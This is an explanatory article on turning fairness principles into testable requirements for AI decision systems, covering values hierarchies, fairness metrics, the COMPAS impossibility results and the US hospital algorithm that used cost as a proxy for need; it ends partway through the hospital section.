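# Turning justice and fairness into technical requirements for AI systems, and what to do when values compete

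## From a principle of fairness to a technical requirement

Fairness in artificial intelligence concerns how computer systems that make or shape decisions about people ought to treat them. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate who will be arrested again. Companies, governments and professional bodies have published many codes of ethics promising that these systems will be fair, most of them since 2016. To build such a system, an engineer needs a technical requirement, meaning a statement about the system that someone can test, for example that its error rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points. Writing one requires replacing the abstract idea of fairness with something measurable, which social scientists call operationalisation. This involves more choices than are apparent from the promise.

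On paper, there is a lot of agreement about AI ethics. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 ethics guidelines from around the world and sorted their content into eleven principles. Justice and fairness appeared in 68 of the 84, second only to transparency, which appeared in 73. No principle appeared in all of them.

The agreement gets thinner on a closer reading. Under the heading of justice, some issuers meant the prevention of bias, while others had in mind respect for diversity, a right to appeal, or fair access to AI and its benefits. Public bodies worried about jobs. Companies wrote a good deal less about discrimination than about fairness and bias. The proposed remedies ran from technical standards and audits to government action. Even the figure of 68 owes something to the sorting, since the researchers put accessibility, redress, plurality and a dozen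 or so other terms into the same bin as fairness. Two of the three authors later went through 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) and again found agreement on generic principles and sharp disagreement about practice. (That makes it an update of the earlier review more than an independent check on it.)

### Three accounts of justice

Part of the disagreement is old and philosophical. Distributive justice concerns who receives benefits and burdens, and the American philosopher John Rawls wrote mainly about this kind. The textbook chapter *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises his difference principle as allowing social and economic inequalities only where they benefit the least advantaged, and only once everyone has basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Procedural justice concerns how an institution reaches a decision, including whether the person affected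 can be heard and can appeal.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to treating rights, power and opportunity as goods to be handed out. In her view, they arise from social processes and relationships, so a structural account of fairness examines how institutions produced an unequal situation.

An automatic speeding fine, an example from the same chapter, shows how people can mean different things by fairness. The machine fines politicians like anyone else, which is fair to someone who cares about applying rules equally. It also fines a woman rushing to hospital to see a sick relative, and she has nobody to explain herself to. Both concerns are procedural, so even people who share one account of justice can disagree. To extend the example, suppose a cleaner and a surgeon pay the same fine. The cleaner loses two days' wages and the surgeon perhaps an hour's, so the cleaner has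 a distributive complaint. Someone living in the district where the city built a wide, fast road and then put most of its cameras may object to those decisions rather than to the size of the fine. All of these people want the system to be fair, but a more accurate camera would not resolve their disagreement.

Academic disciplines divide along similar lines, and can be slow to notice because they all use the word "fairness". *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) traces how several fields use it. American lawyers speak of disparate impact when a practice is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic covered by discrimination law, such as sex, race or caste. Lending by postcode can have this effect where ethnic groups live in separate areas. The postcode is then a proxy for ethnicity (a measured quantity that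 stands in for another), so deleting ethnicity from the data does not remove its influence on the system's decisions. Lawyers also use "fair" to mean due process, which includes access to the evidence and the reasoning, and an opportunity to challenge them. Many social scientists think that social practices create race, and doubt that an analyst can treat it as just another variable to remove or control for.

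Mathematicians have long studied fairness as a property of a division. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut and the other choose, so that neither envies the other's slice. But people do not always prefer a mathematically optimal division to one they have negotiated, according to research by Lee and Baykal that Mulligan and colleagues cite.

Computing research mostly uses the distributive sense of fairness. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness by the distribution of outcomes, and 19 of them also by how decisions are made. The human-science articles focused on structural inequality and power. That contrast is probably somewhat overdrawn, because criticism of engineers' approaches was one of the criteria for including a human-science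 article, but this doesn't affect the finding about the software engineering reviews.

### The values hierarchy

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2013) proposed making this translation in steps, using a values hierarchy. The hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Norms are the properties or capabilities that a technology should have to support a value. One of his examples, mentioned in Delft Design for Values (2018), was chicken husbandry. Concern for the birds' welfare might become a norm that each bird has room to move, and then a requirement for a minimum floor area per bird.

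That floor area does not follow logically from the word "welfare". Aizenberg and van den Hoven, who applied the hierarchy to AI in *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020), stress that the link between levels is not deductive. A requirement exists "for the sake of" the norm above it. For example, it may be a means to the norm, or it may only remove an obstacle to it.

Each step adds a judgement. To turn a value into norms, the designer has to decide whether each norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether the whole set is enough. Someone who turns fairness into "no bias between groups" and stops there has decided, perhaps without noticing, that appeals are not part of fairness. To turn a norm into a requirement, the designer has to decide where the norm applies, what exactly to aim for and by what means. For a statistical requirement, this means choosing which groups to compare,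 which errors to count and how large a gap to tolerate. The designer also has to consider whether the chosen quantity measures the original value, which researchers call construct validity. A US hospital algorithm failed in this respect because it used cost as a proxy for medical need.

Writing the hierarchy down lets outsiders see where these choices were made and challenge them. Engineers keep returning to the idea. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), for example, describes a similar translation from values to measurable indicators and enforceable constraints, and illustrates it with fairness in a hospital triage system.

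### The Delft fairness norms

Lazo (2020), a master's student at Delft University of Technology, tried to translate fairness as a whole into technical requirements in *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness*. He took four dimensions of fairness from organisational justice, a field that studies what leads people in organisations to judge a decision fair. They cover the outcome (distributive), the process (procedural), the explanation (informational) and the personal treatment (interpersonal). He specified these as 31 norms for automated decision systems: 2 distributive, 16 procedural, 6 informational and 7 interpersonal.

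The engineering literature has nearly the opposite emphasis. The two distributive norms are very broad, though. They require the system to allocate outcomes consistently with its goals and to take the relevant characteristics into account, which leaves open almost everything people argue about. Many of the other norms use words like "sufficient" and "reasonable", which no one can test without first deciding what they mean. Lazo also warns that organisational justice is a descriptive theory. It is about what people perceive as fair, and they might see a courteous, well-explained decision as fair even when it is unjust.

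Lazo's worked example is a hypothetical regional bank that wants to automate its loan decisions. One procedural norm is that applicants should have enough control over the process. Lazo turned this into a requirement that applicants can give reasons for their application, since the standard form may miss something important. He then turned that requirement into a text box on the form. A tester can check for the text box in seconds, but the form would pass even if nobody read what applicants wrote. He set aside another norm, that applicants should have influence over the outcome itself, as unsuitable for a bank lending its own money.

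The norm against undesirable bias took more work. While Lazo was still settling the requirements, the requirement to suppress bias conflicted with the requirement to make the model as accurate as possible. He proposed ranking the two by pairwise comparison, judged accuracy "fairly more important", and gave it a 6 on a scale from 0 to 9. This score reduced the whole argument about what a bank owes its applicants to one number, and another designer could have chosen 3. He chose what suppressing bias would mean in the software only later, in the design phase. He used a decision tree from a fairness toolkit, Aequitas, to pick among statistical measures, and at one branch he had to say whether the bank's records of good and bad borrowers were the truth. He decided that they were not, because the bank has no data on people it refused who would have repaid. That answer led him to counterfactual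 fairness, under which an applicant should get the same decision as they would if they belonged to a different protected group.

Lazo tried a spreadsheet prototype on 12 staff members, students and graduates at Delft, in sessions of about an hour. Each designed a loan system for fairness and then audited a finished design. In roughly half an hour, they wrote just under four requirements each on average. These and two that Lazo had supplied led to about 17 explicit design decisions and six written justifications. They made about 15 comparisons between pairs of requirements and found two or three conflicts. One participant made 36 comparisons and found two, which suggests the method would scale badly to a real system with hundreds of requirements.

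Eleven of the 12 participants rated the prototype useful. Lazo calls this conclusive evidence of its usefulness, which is too strong a claim for a trial of 12 people from one university with no comparison group. The trial does suggest that people with little background in fairness can use a list of norms to think of requirements they might otherwise miss, as several participants reported. It cannot show that the resulting systems would be fairer, as Lazo acknowledges, because nobody built one. It also didn't test how to resolve a conflict, which would have required the people with a stake in the outcome. The most interesting result may be an incidental one, that only seven of the 12 said they would consider the design's decision fair if it went against them, though all had audited the same design with its assumptions laid out in front of them.

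### The confusion matrix

Most statistical requirements for fairness come from one small table, the confusion matrix, which compares what a system predicted with what happened. Suppose a lender's model flags applicants who it predicts will default. Default is the target variable, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. Here are invented figures for 1,000 people from one group, on the generous assumption that the lender finds out what all of them would have done:

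| | Defaults | Repays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| **Not flagged** | 50 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 750 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the model predicted the outcome it was built to detect, not that the outcome is good. In this table, a false positive is a reliable borrower whom the lender turns away. Some writers, including Lazo, count getting the loan as the positive outcome, so their false positive is a person who got a loan but should not have. It is worth checking which definition an author uses.

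The measures differ mostly in what they divide by:

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that has the predicted outcome | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the system selects or flags | 250 of 1,000, or 25% |
| False positive rate | Among people without the outcome, the share wrongly flagged | 100 of 800, or 12.5% |
| False positive share | Among everyone in the group, the share wrongly flagged | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
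| Positive predictive value | Among people flagged, the share rightly flagged | 150 of 250, or 60% |
| False discovery rate | Among people flagged, the share wrongly flagged | 100 of 250, or 40% |

A report on the same hundred people can therefore correctly give 10%, 12.5% or 40%. An applicant who knows she will repay has most reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is the chance that the lender will wrongly flag someone like her. A loan officer looking at a flagged file wants the positive predictive value.

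An engineer can turn any of these measures into a fairness requirement by computing it for two or more groups and limiting the gap. The impact ratio compares selection rates by dividing a group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the lender approves everyone it does not flag, it approves 75% of the group above. If it approves 60% of another group, that group's impact ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.75, or 0.8. The same decisions give a different result if being flagged counts as the selection. The rates are then 25% and 40%, and the lower ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.40, or 0.625.

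Meeting such a requirement does not make a system fair. Mulligan and colleagues describe a model that accepts 80% of men on some sensible basis. To accept women at the same rate, its owner draws a random number from one to ten for each woman and rejects her if the number is nine or ten. The selection rates are then equal, but the women's qualifications played no part in the decisions. Mulligan and colleagues conclude that these criteria are best understood as checks for particular kinds of unfairness, which a decent system would probably pass, but that passing them is not sufficient for fairness.

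### Three kinds of conflict

Requirements that each look reasonable can conflict, even when they serve the same value. For example, a lender may try to be fair by seeking both equal false positive rates and equal positive predictive values across two groups. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, led researchers to prove that a lender generally cannot have both.

Different values can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of developers who want ever larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while people want more control over their own data. Lazo's imaginary bank faces a similar conflict. If applicants may withhold information, the bank can no longer show that it treats similar applicants alike, so Lazo settled for consistency "to a certain degree". Some of these conflicts may come from the formulas rather than the values behind them. *Tensions Between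 the Proxies of Human Values in AI* argues this about the standard mathematical definitions of privacy, fairness and transparency, and proposes working out more compatible definitions for each setting.

The interests of the people a system serves can also conflict with those of the people it harms. These conflicts are easy to miss because the confusion matrix usually leaves out the second group. Even if a chatbot's error rates are equal across all its users, they don't measure harm to the workers who labelled violent text to train it, or to the households downwind of the turbines that power it. The ethics codes are also weakest here. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of the 84 documents they reviewed and solidarity in 6.

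*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) argues that principles are of little practical use until people face such conflicts. It draws on medical ethics, which has used four principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) for decades. Even the strongest defenders of principles in that field accept that doctors also need an account of how to apply and balance them. The paper notes that nearly everyone can endorse AI for "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to very little, while many people dissent from a more binding pledge, such as one not to develop autonomous weapons.

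Whittlestone and colleagues' main example is a statement by a UK House of Lords committee that no one should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. This would rule out a diagnostic system that is more accurate than doctors but that nobody can fully explain, even if every patient wanted it. The objection is that the rule does not mention this tradeoff, which the committee may have been right to accept. Whittlestone and colleagues write that high-level principles like this one can look like the outcome of a debate when they are "simply postponing it".

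They separate strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another, from tensions that exist only because of current technology or social arrangements. They want wide public involvement in deciding strict trade-offs, because a cost-benefit calculation tends to hide value judgements in its numbers. For the other tensions, research may find a way to get more of both values. But they concede that this helps only those who can wait. An organisation that deploys today's technology still has to make the trade-off.

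Whittlestone and colleagues make a philosophical argument based on a handful of examples, but the larger review by Jobin and colleagues supports it. Across the guidelines in that review, it was unclear which principles should come first and how to resolve conflicts between them. Whittlestone and colleagues call for extensive public engagement but say little about who should decide if the public still disagrees afterwards.

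## COMPAS: why one risk score cannot meet every definition of fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that many US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation that made the tool notorious, describes how scores of this kind inform decisions at every stage of a criminal case, starting with the size of a defendant's bond. A judge receives the score and makes the decision.

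In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive at the jail. The software produces separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of missing a court date. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The 137 questions cover topics such as earlier arrests, work, housing, drug use and crime among friends and family, but not race. The software's maker, equivant, objected in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the questions measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Outsiders cannot check how the rest combine, because the company keeps the calculation secret.

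### The Broward County figures

ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives error rates for the 7,214 people its reporters could follow for two years. They counted anyone arrested for a new crime in that time as a reoffender and treated a medium or high score as a flag. The base rates below follow from the published counts.

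| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of people** | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| **Base rate (arrested again)** | 51% | 39% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. White defendants benefited from the opposite error, since nearly half of those who were rearrested had been rated low risk.

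Some critics thought a medium score should not count as a flag. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the disparity in false positives grew to about three to one. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova also checked whether criminal history explained the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), she reports that among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7, so these factors explain part of the gap, but much of it remains.

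Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure, and that what matters to a judge is whether a given score means the same risk for everyone. Positive predictive values were similar for the two groups, as ProPublica's own table shows. Other researchers checked each score separately and found the scores calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were arrested again at about the same rate whatever their race. For example, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

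### Deriving the conflict

Both sides had done their sums correctly. Chouldechova showed that their findings are connected by an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The identity follows from counting correct and wrong flags. Correct flags, the reoffenders who were flagged, make up p × (1−FNR) of the group. Wrong flags make up (1−p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1−PPV)/PPV, so a PPV of 60% means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the share of correct flags by this ratio gives the share of wrong flags, and dividing that by 1−p gives the identity.

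Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a score has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Reoffend** | 500 | 300 |
| **Rightly flagged** | 300 | 180 |
| **Wrongly flagged** | 200 | 120 |
| **Do not reoffend** | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

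In this example, a larger share of people who will not reoffend are wrongly flagged in group A than in the other group, even though nobody treated group A more harshly. Group A has more reoffenders, so the score produces more correct flags. It also produces more wrong flags, because there are two for every three correct ones, and these fall on a smaller number of people who will not reoffend.

The same thing happened in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white ones, the difference in base rates alone would have raised their false positive rate to 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. The actual rate was 45%, mostly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were rearrested than of the white ones.

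Chouldechova lists three options, each of which leaves one measure unequal between the groups. A developer can keep positive predictive values and false positive rates equal and let false negative rates differ. In Broward County, this would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested, up from 28%. A developer can instead keep positive predictive values and false negative rates equal and let false positive rates differ, as in the calculation that gave 38% against 23%. COMPAS did neither, since both its error rates differed between the groups. The third option is to equalise both error rates and let positive predictive values differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice, because the others tend to reduce the burden on one part of a group by increasing it elsewhere.

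### The general theorem

Many scores are probabilities rather than flags, and for these there is a parallel result. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the predicted outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
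- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions in only two cases. One is perfect prediction, where everybody gets a score of 0% or 100% and the score is always right. The other is when the groups have equal base rates. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then meets all three conditions, although that score can't tell people apart. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a judge estimating risks by instinct faces the same limit as a computer. Amsterdam later found the same conflict in its own data when it tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model.

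The theorem concerns exact equality, which few people would demand in practice, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score comes very close to meeting all three conditions, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. In a place like Broward County, where neither is true, a score cannot come arbitrarily close to meeting all three, though a compromise is still possible.

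If the false negative rate stays at 40% in both invented groups, but the positive predictive value is 65% in group A and 55% in group B, the false positive rates are 32% and 21%. Letting the predictive values differ by ten points has halved the gap in false positive rates. With predictive values of 70% and 50%, the false positive rates are equal, at about 26%. Chouldechova found that in the Broward data, too, letting positive predictive values differ by even five points made a large range of error rates possible. The arithmetic allows these combinations, but a developer would still need a model that could achieve them.

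The theorem still allows better information to improve several measures together. If the positive predictive value rises to 80% and the false negative rate falls to 20% in both invented groups, the false positive rates drop from 40% and 17% to 20% and 9%. People in both groups who will not reoffend are less likely to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 23 points to 11. But group A's rate is still 2.3 times group B's. An engineer would therefore record progress if the requirement limits the difference between the rates, but not if it limits their ratio. Most research uses the difference. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) studies the ratio and proves further impossibility results about the data, the learning algorithm and the range of models a developer can choose from.

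*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. It also distinguishes exact from approximate fairness. A developer who removes only part of the information about group membership from the data can keep some of the data's predictive power, and the paper works out the best available tradeoffs between removing that information and keeping predictive power.

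Someone still has to choose among those combinations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reaches the usual conclusion that no metric is perfect and that practitioners must choose trade-offs that suit the setting. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that AI policy documents give practitioners little help with this choice.

### The price in public safety

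Fairness requirements can also conflict with the score's purpose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to measure this conflict using data on 3,377 of the Broward defendants. They trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, and imagined a county that detains 30% of defendants before trial. Detaining everyone above a single level of risk, regardless of race, prevents the most violent crime. They then looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime while also meeting a fairness requirement.

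| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal detention rates for Black and white defendants** | 17% | 9% |
| **Equal false positive rates** | 14% | 7% |
| **Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions** | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means the county would have released the person if it had considered only safety. Because jail capacity is fixed, each low-risk detainee takes the place of someone riskier.

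Ignoring fairness also does harm. Under the single cutoff, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among those who were not later arrested for violence, the rates were 32% and 14%.

The estimates in the table have several limits. They compare each fair rule with an ideal rule rather than with what Broward's judges were doing, so adopting a fair rule might still make the county safer than it was. The calculation treats every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful, and it leaves out long-term effects, such as those of losing a job while in jail. It counts crimes over two years, although a trial may end pretrial detention much sooner. The percentages apply to violent crime by released defendants rather than to all violent crime in the county.

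The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues in a draft paper that the general trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a myth, and that the real choice is about which metrics to accept and whose interests come first. He is right that the trade-off does not always hold, because a county using a poor model can switch to one that is both fairer and more accurate. But once the data, the goal and the range of possible rules are fixed, adding a fairness requirement cannot improve the best achievable result, and in Broward County it made that result worse.

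Equalizing detention rates or false positive rates also requires a different cutoff for each race. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. Many people would call that unfair in itself, and it is legally risky in the United States.

### Arrests are not crimes

All of these figures use arrest as a proxy for reoffending, but police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Some of the "false positives" in the Broward data probably did reoffend but were not arrested. These errors would matter less if police caught offenders from every group at the same rate.

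Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%, so the fairness measures conflict in the data even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. A score that is calibrated for arrest can also be miscalibrated for reoffending. If a score of 30% correctly gives the chance of arrest in both groups, it corresponds to a 40% chance of reoffending in the heavily policed group and 60% in the other. A score that carries the same risk of arrest for everyone, as Northpointe said of COMPAS, can therefore overstate the danger from one group relative to another. Nobody can tell from arrest records alone how far this applies to Broward County.

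According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset also included too many reoffenders because ProPublica misapplied the two-year cutoff, which raised the overall base rate from 36% to 45%. The error barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands, but it inflates the positive predictive value. Combining the published error rates with the corrected base rate lowers the overall value from 61% to about 52%, so nearly half the people COMPAS flagged were not arrested again within two years.

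### Do unequal error rates make a score unfair?

One response to the theorem is to deny that all the conflicting measures are requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues this with an imaginary case. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It is hard to see how these predictions could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

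By chance, room A has 12 people with coins labelled 75% and 8 with coins labelled 12.5%. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 60% and 10 have coins labelled 40%. If the coins land exactly in proportion, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. These rates differ because room B has more coins that are hard to predict. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

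This does show that unequal error rates alone cannot prove a score unfair. It also shows that equal base rates make it possible to meet all the criteria but do not guarantee it, contrary to a common misreading of the theorem. Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being in a room does not change how a coin lands.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden in which Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi argue that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. COMPAS makes a different type of prediction from the one in Hedden's coin example, where each coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin. A defendant's score is inferred from what other people with similar records and answers did, and the defendant can object to being judged by their behaviour.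 Nobody in Hedden's example has that complaint, so the example cannot show that the complaint is groundless.

Calibration, the criterion that survives, still allows deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In their example, Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%, and the rule is to detain anyone with a risk above 30%. The official uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants are detained. Hedden can accept this, because he thinks calibration may be necessary for fairness but never claims it is enough. It is a problem for anyone who defends COMPAS on calibration alone.

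The philosopher Lily Hu raises a deeper objection in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024). People value calibration because a calibrated score seems to mean the same thing whoever receives it. But everyone belongs to many groups, and Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them. For any other predictor, one can always define a group made up of the people it got wrong. Calibration can fail even for ordinary groups such as men and women. ProPublica found that 61% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 48% of women with the same rating. A judge therefore cannot conclude from calibration by race alone that a Black woman's high score means the same thing as a white man's. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

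Hu's objection removes the main reason for ranking calibration above the other group measures, but it does not favor ProPublica's side, because Hu makes the same objection to those measures. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts calibration's special status for another reason. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why an algorithm should be different.

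The legal scholar Deborah Hellman comes closer to ProPublica's position. Her article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) separates what a judge should believe from what a judge should do. Northpointe's measure, equal positive predictive values, helps a judge decide how far to believe a score. Fairness usually concerns how people treat one another, so Hellman thinks this is the wrong kind of measure for judging it. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward County, COMPAS tended to err towards caution with Black defendants, whose false positive rate was 1.6 times their false negative rate, and towards leniency with white defendants, whose false positive rate was about half their false negative rate.

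Hedden's rooms also count against this measure, since the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. But Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it. For example, the data may be biased, or the score may add to an earlier injustice.

She proposes making the score more accurate, and would let developers use race to do so. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones, and a model that includes race can give housing a different weight for each group. She argues that US law permits more of this than developers assume. In the Broward data, however, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that adding race to their model did not improve its predictions. This is only a weak test of her proposal, because a model can include race as one more factor and still give housing the same weight for both groups.

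### Changing what surrounds the score

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) that the dilemma comes from judging fairness at a single point of decision. A college that admits applicants strictly by their grades treats applicants with the same grades equally, but it also passes on the effects of unequal schools. Green calls the equivalent approach in computing "formal algorithmic fairness". He proposes replacing it with "substantive algorithmic fairness", which aims to reduce the disparities that exist before a decision and the harm that follows from it.

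The harm from unequal false positive rates depends on what happens to people who are flagged as high risk. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty than others. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates, which was 21 percentage points in Broward County. If a flag means 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended spend about six more days there on average than comparable white defendants. If a flag means an offer of help with housing, the same gap does far less harm, although people wrongly rated as low risk may miss out on that help.

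This makes the conflict less important but doesn't remove it. The identity still applies to any score that remains in use, and Green's other aim, reducing the disparities that lead to different base rates, could take decades, while judges have to decide cases now. Hedden thinks the algorithm itself may be perfectly fair, but his advice is much the same as Green's. He compares the algorithm to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city might do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners than to complicate the charge. He also acknowledges that a company selling risk scores cannot reform taxes or criminal justice.

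Using a risk score may change the base rates. The impossibility theorems treat each group's base rate as fixed, but *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, people respond to how a classifier treats them, so each group's base rate depends partly on the policy. For example, if detention makes people lose their jobs and become more likely to reoffend, a court that wrongly detains more people from one group may help create the difference in reoffending that its score then reflects.

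## The US hospital algorithm that measured cost instead of need

US hospitals use an algorithm to find patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Researchers could compare the scores with patients' health because medical records include health information as well as the cost of treatment. Nobody can make the equivalent check on COMPAS scores, because it would require data on crimes that never led to an arrest.

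The algorithm helps hospitals choose patients for high-risk care management. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the algorithm as Impact Pro, a product of the insurer UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum.

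### Equal scores, unequal health

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with equal scores by counting their active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 on average and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Judging by earlier research, the difference in diabetes alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

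The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They compared a white patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The swaps that produced the 46.5% figure relied on patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which no algorithm knows in advance. When the researchers trained a model to predict health instead of cost, the share was 26.7%. Many people misread 46.5% as the result a better algorithm would achieve. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), for example, write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share to that level.

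### How cost replaced need

To find the patients who will benefit most, a hospital would have to estimate how much the programme would help each person. That is hard, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is hard to measure too, so developers commonly use cost as a proxy for it. This algorithm uses a year of insurance claims to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs include diagnoses, medications, past costs, age and sex, but not race.

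Cost is an understandable choice because sicker people generally need and receive more care, insurers already hold the data, and one purpose of the programmes is to save money. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The gap was $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among people with the same specific conditions. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

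Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Even insured patients may lack transport or time off work. Some have little trust in doctors, and doctors may treat them differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Researchers cannot separate these factors using the hospital data, but any of them would lower spending without making the patient healthier.

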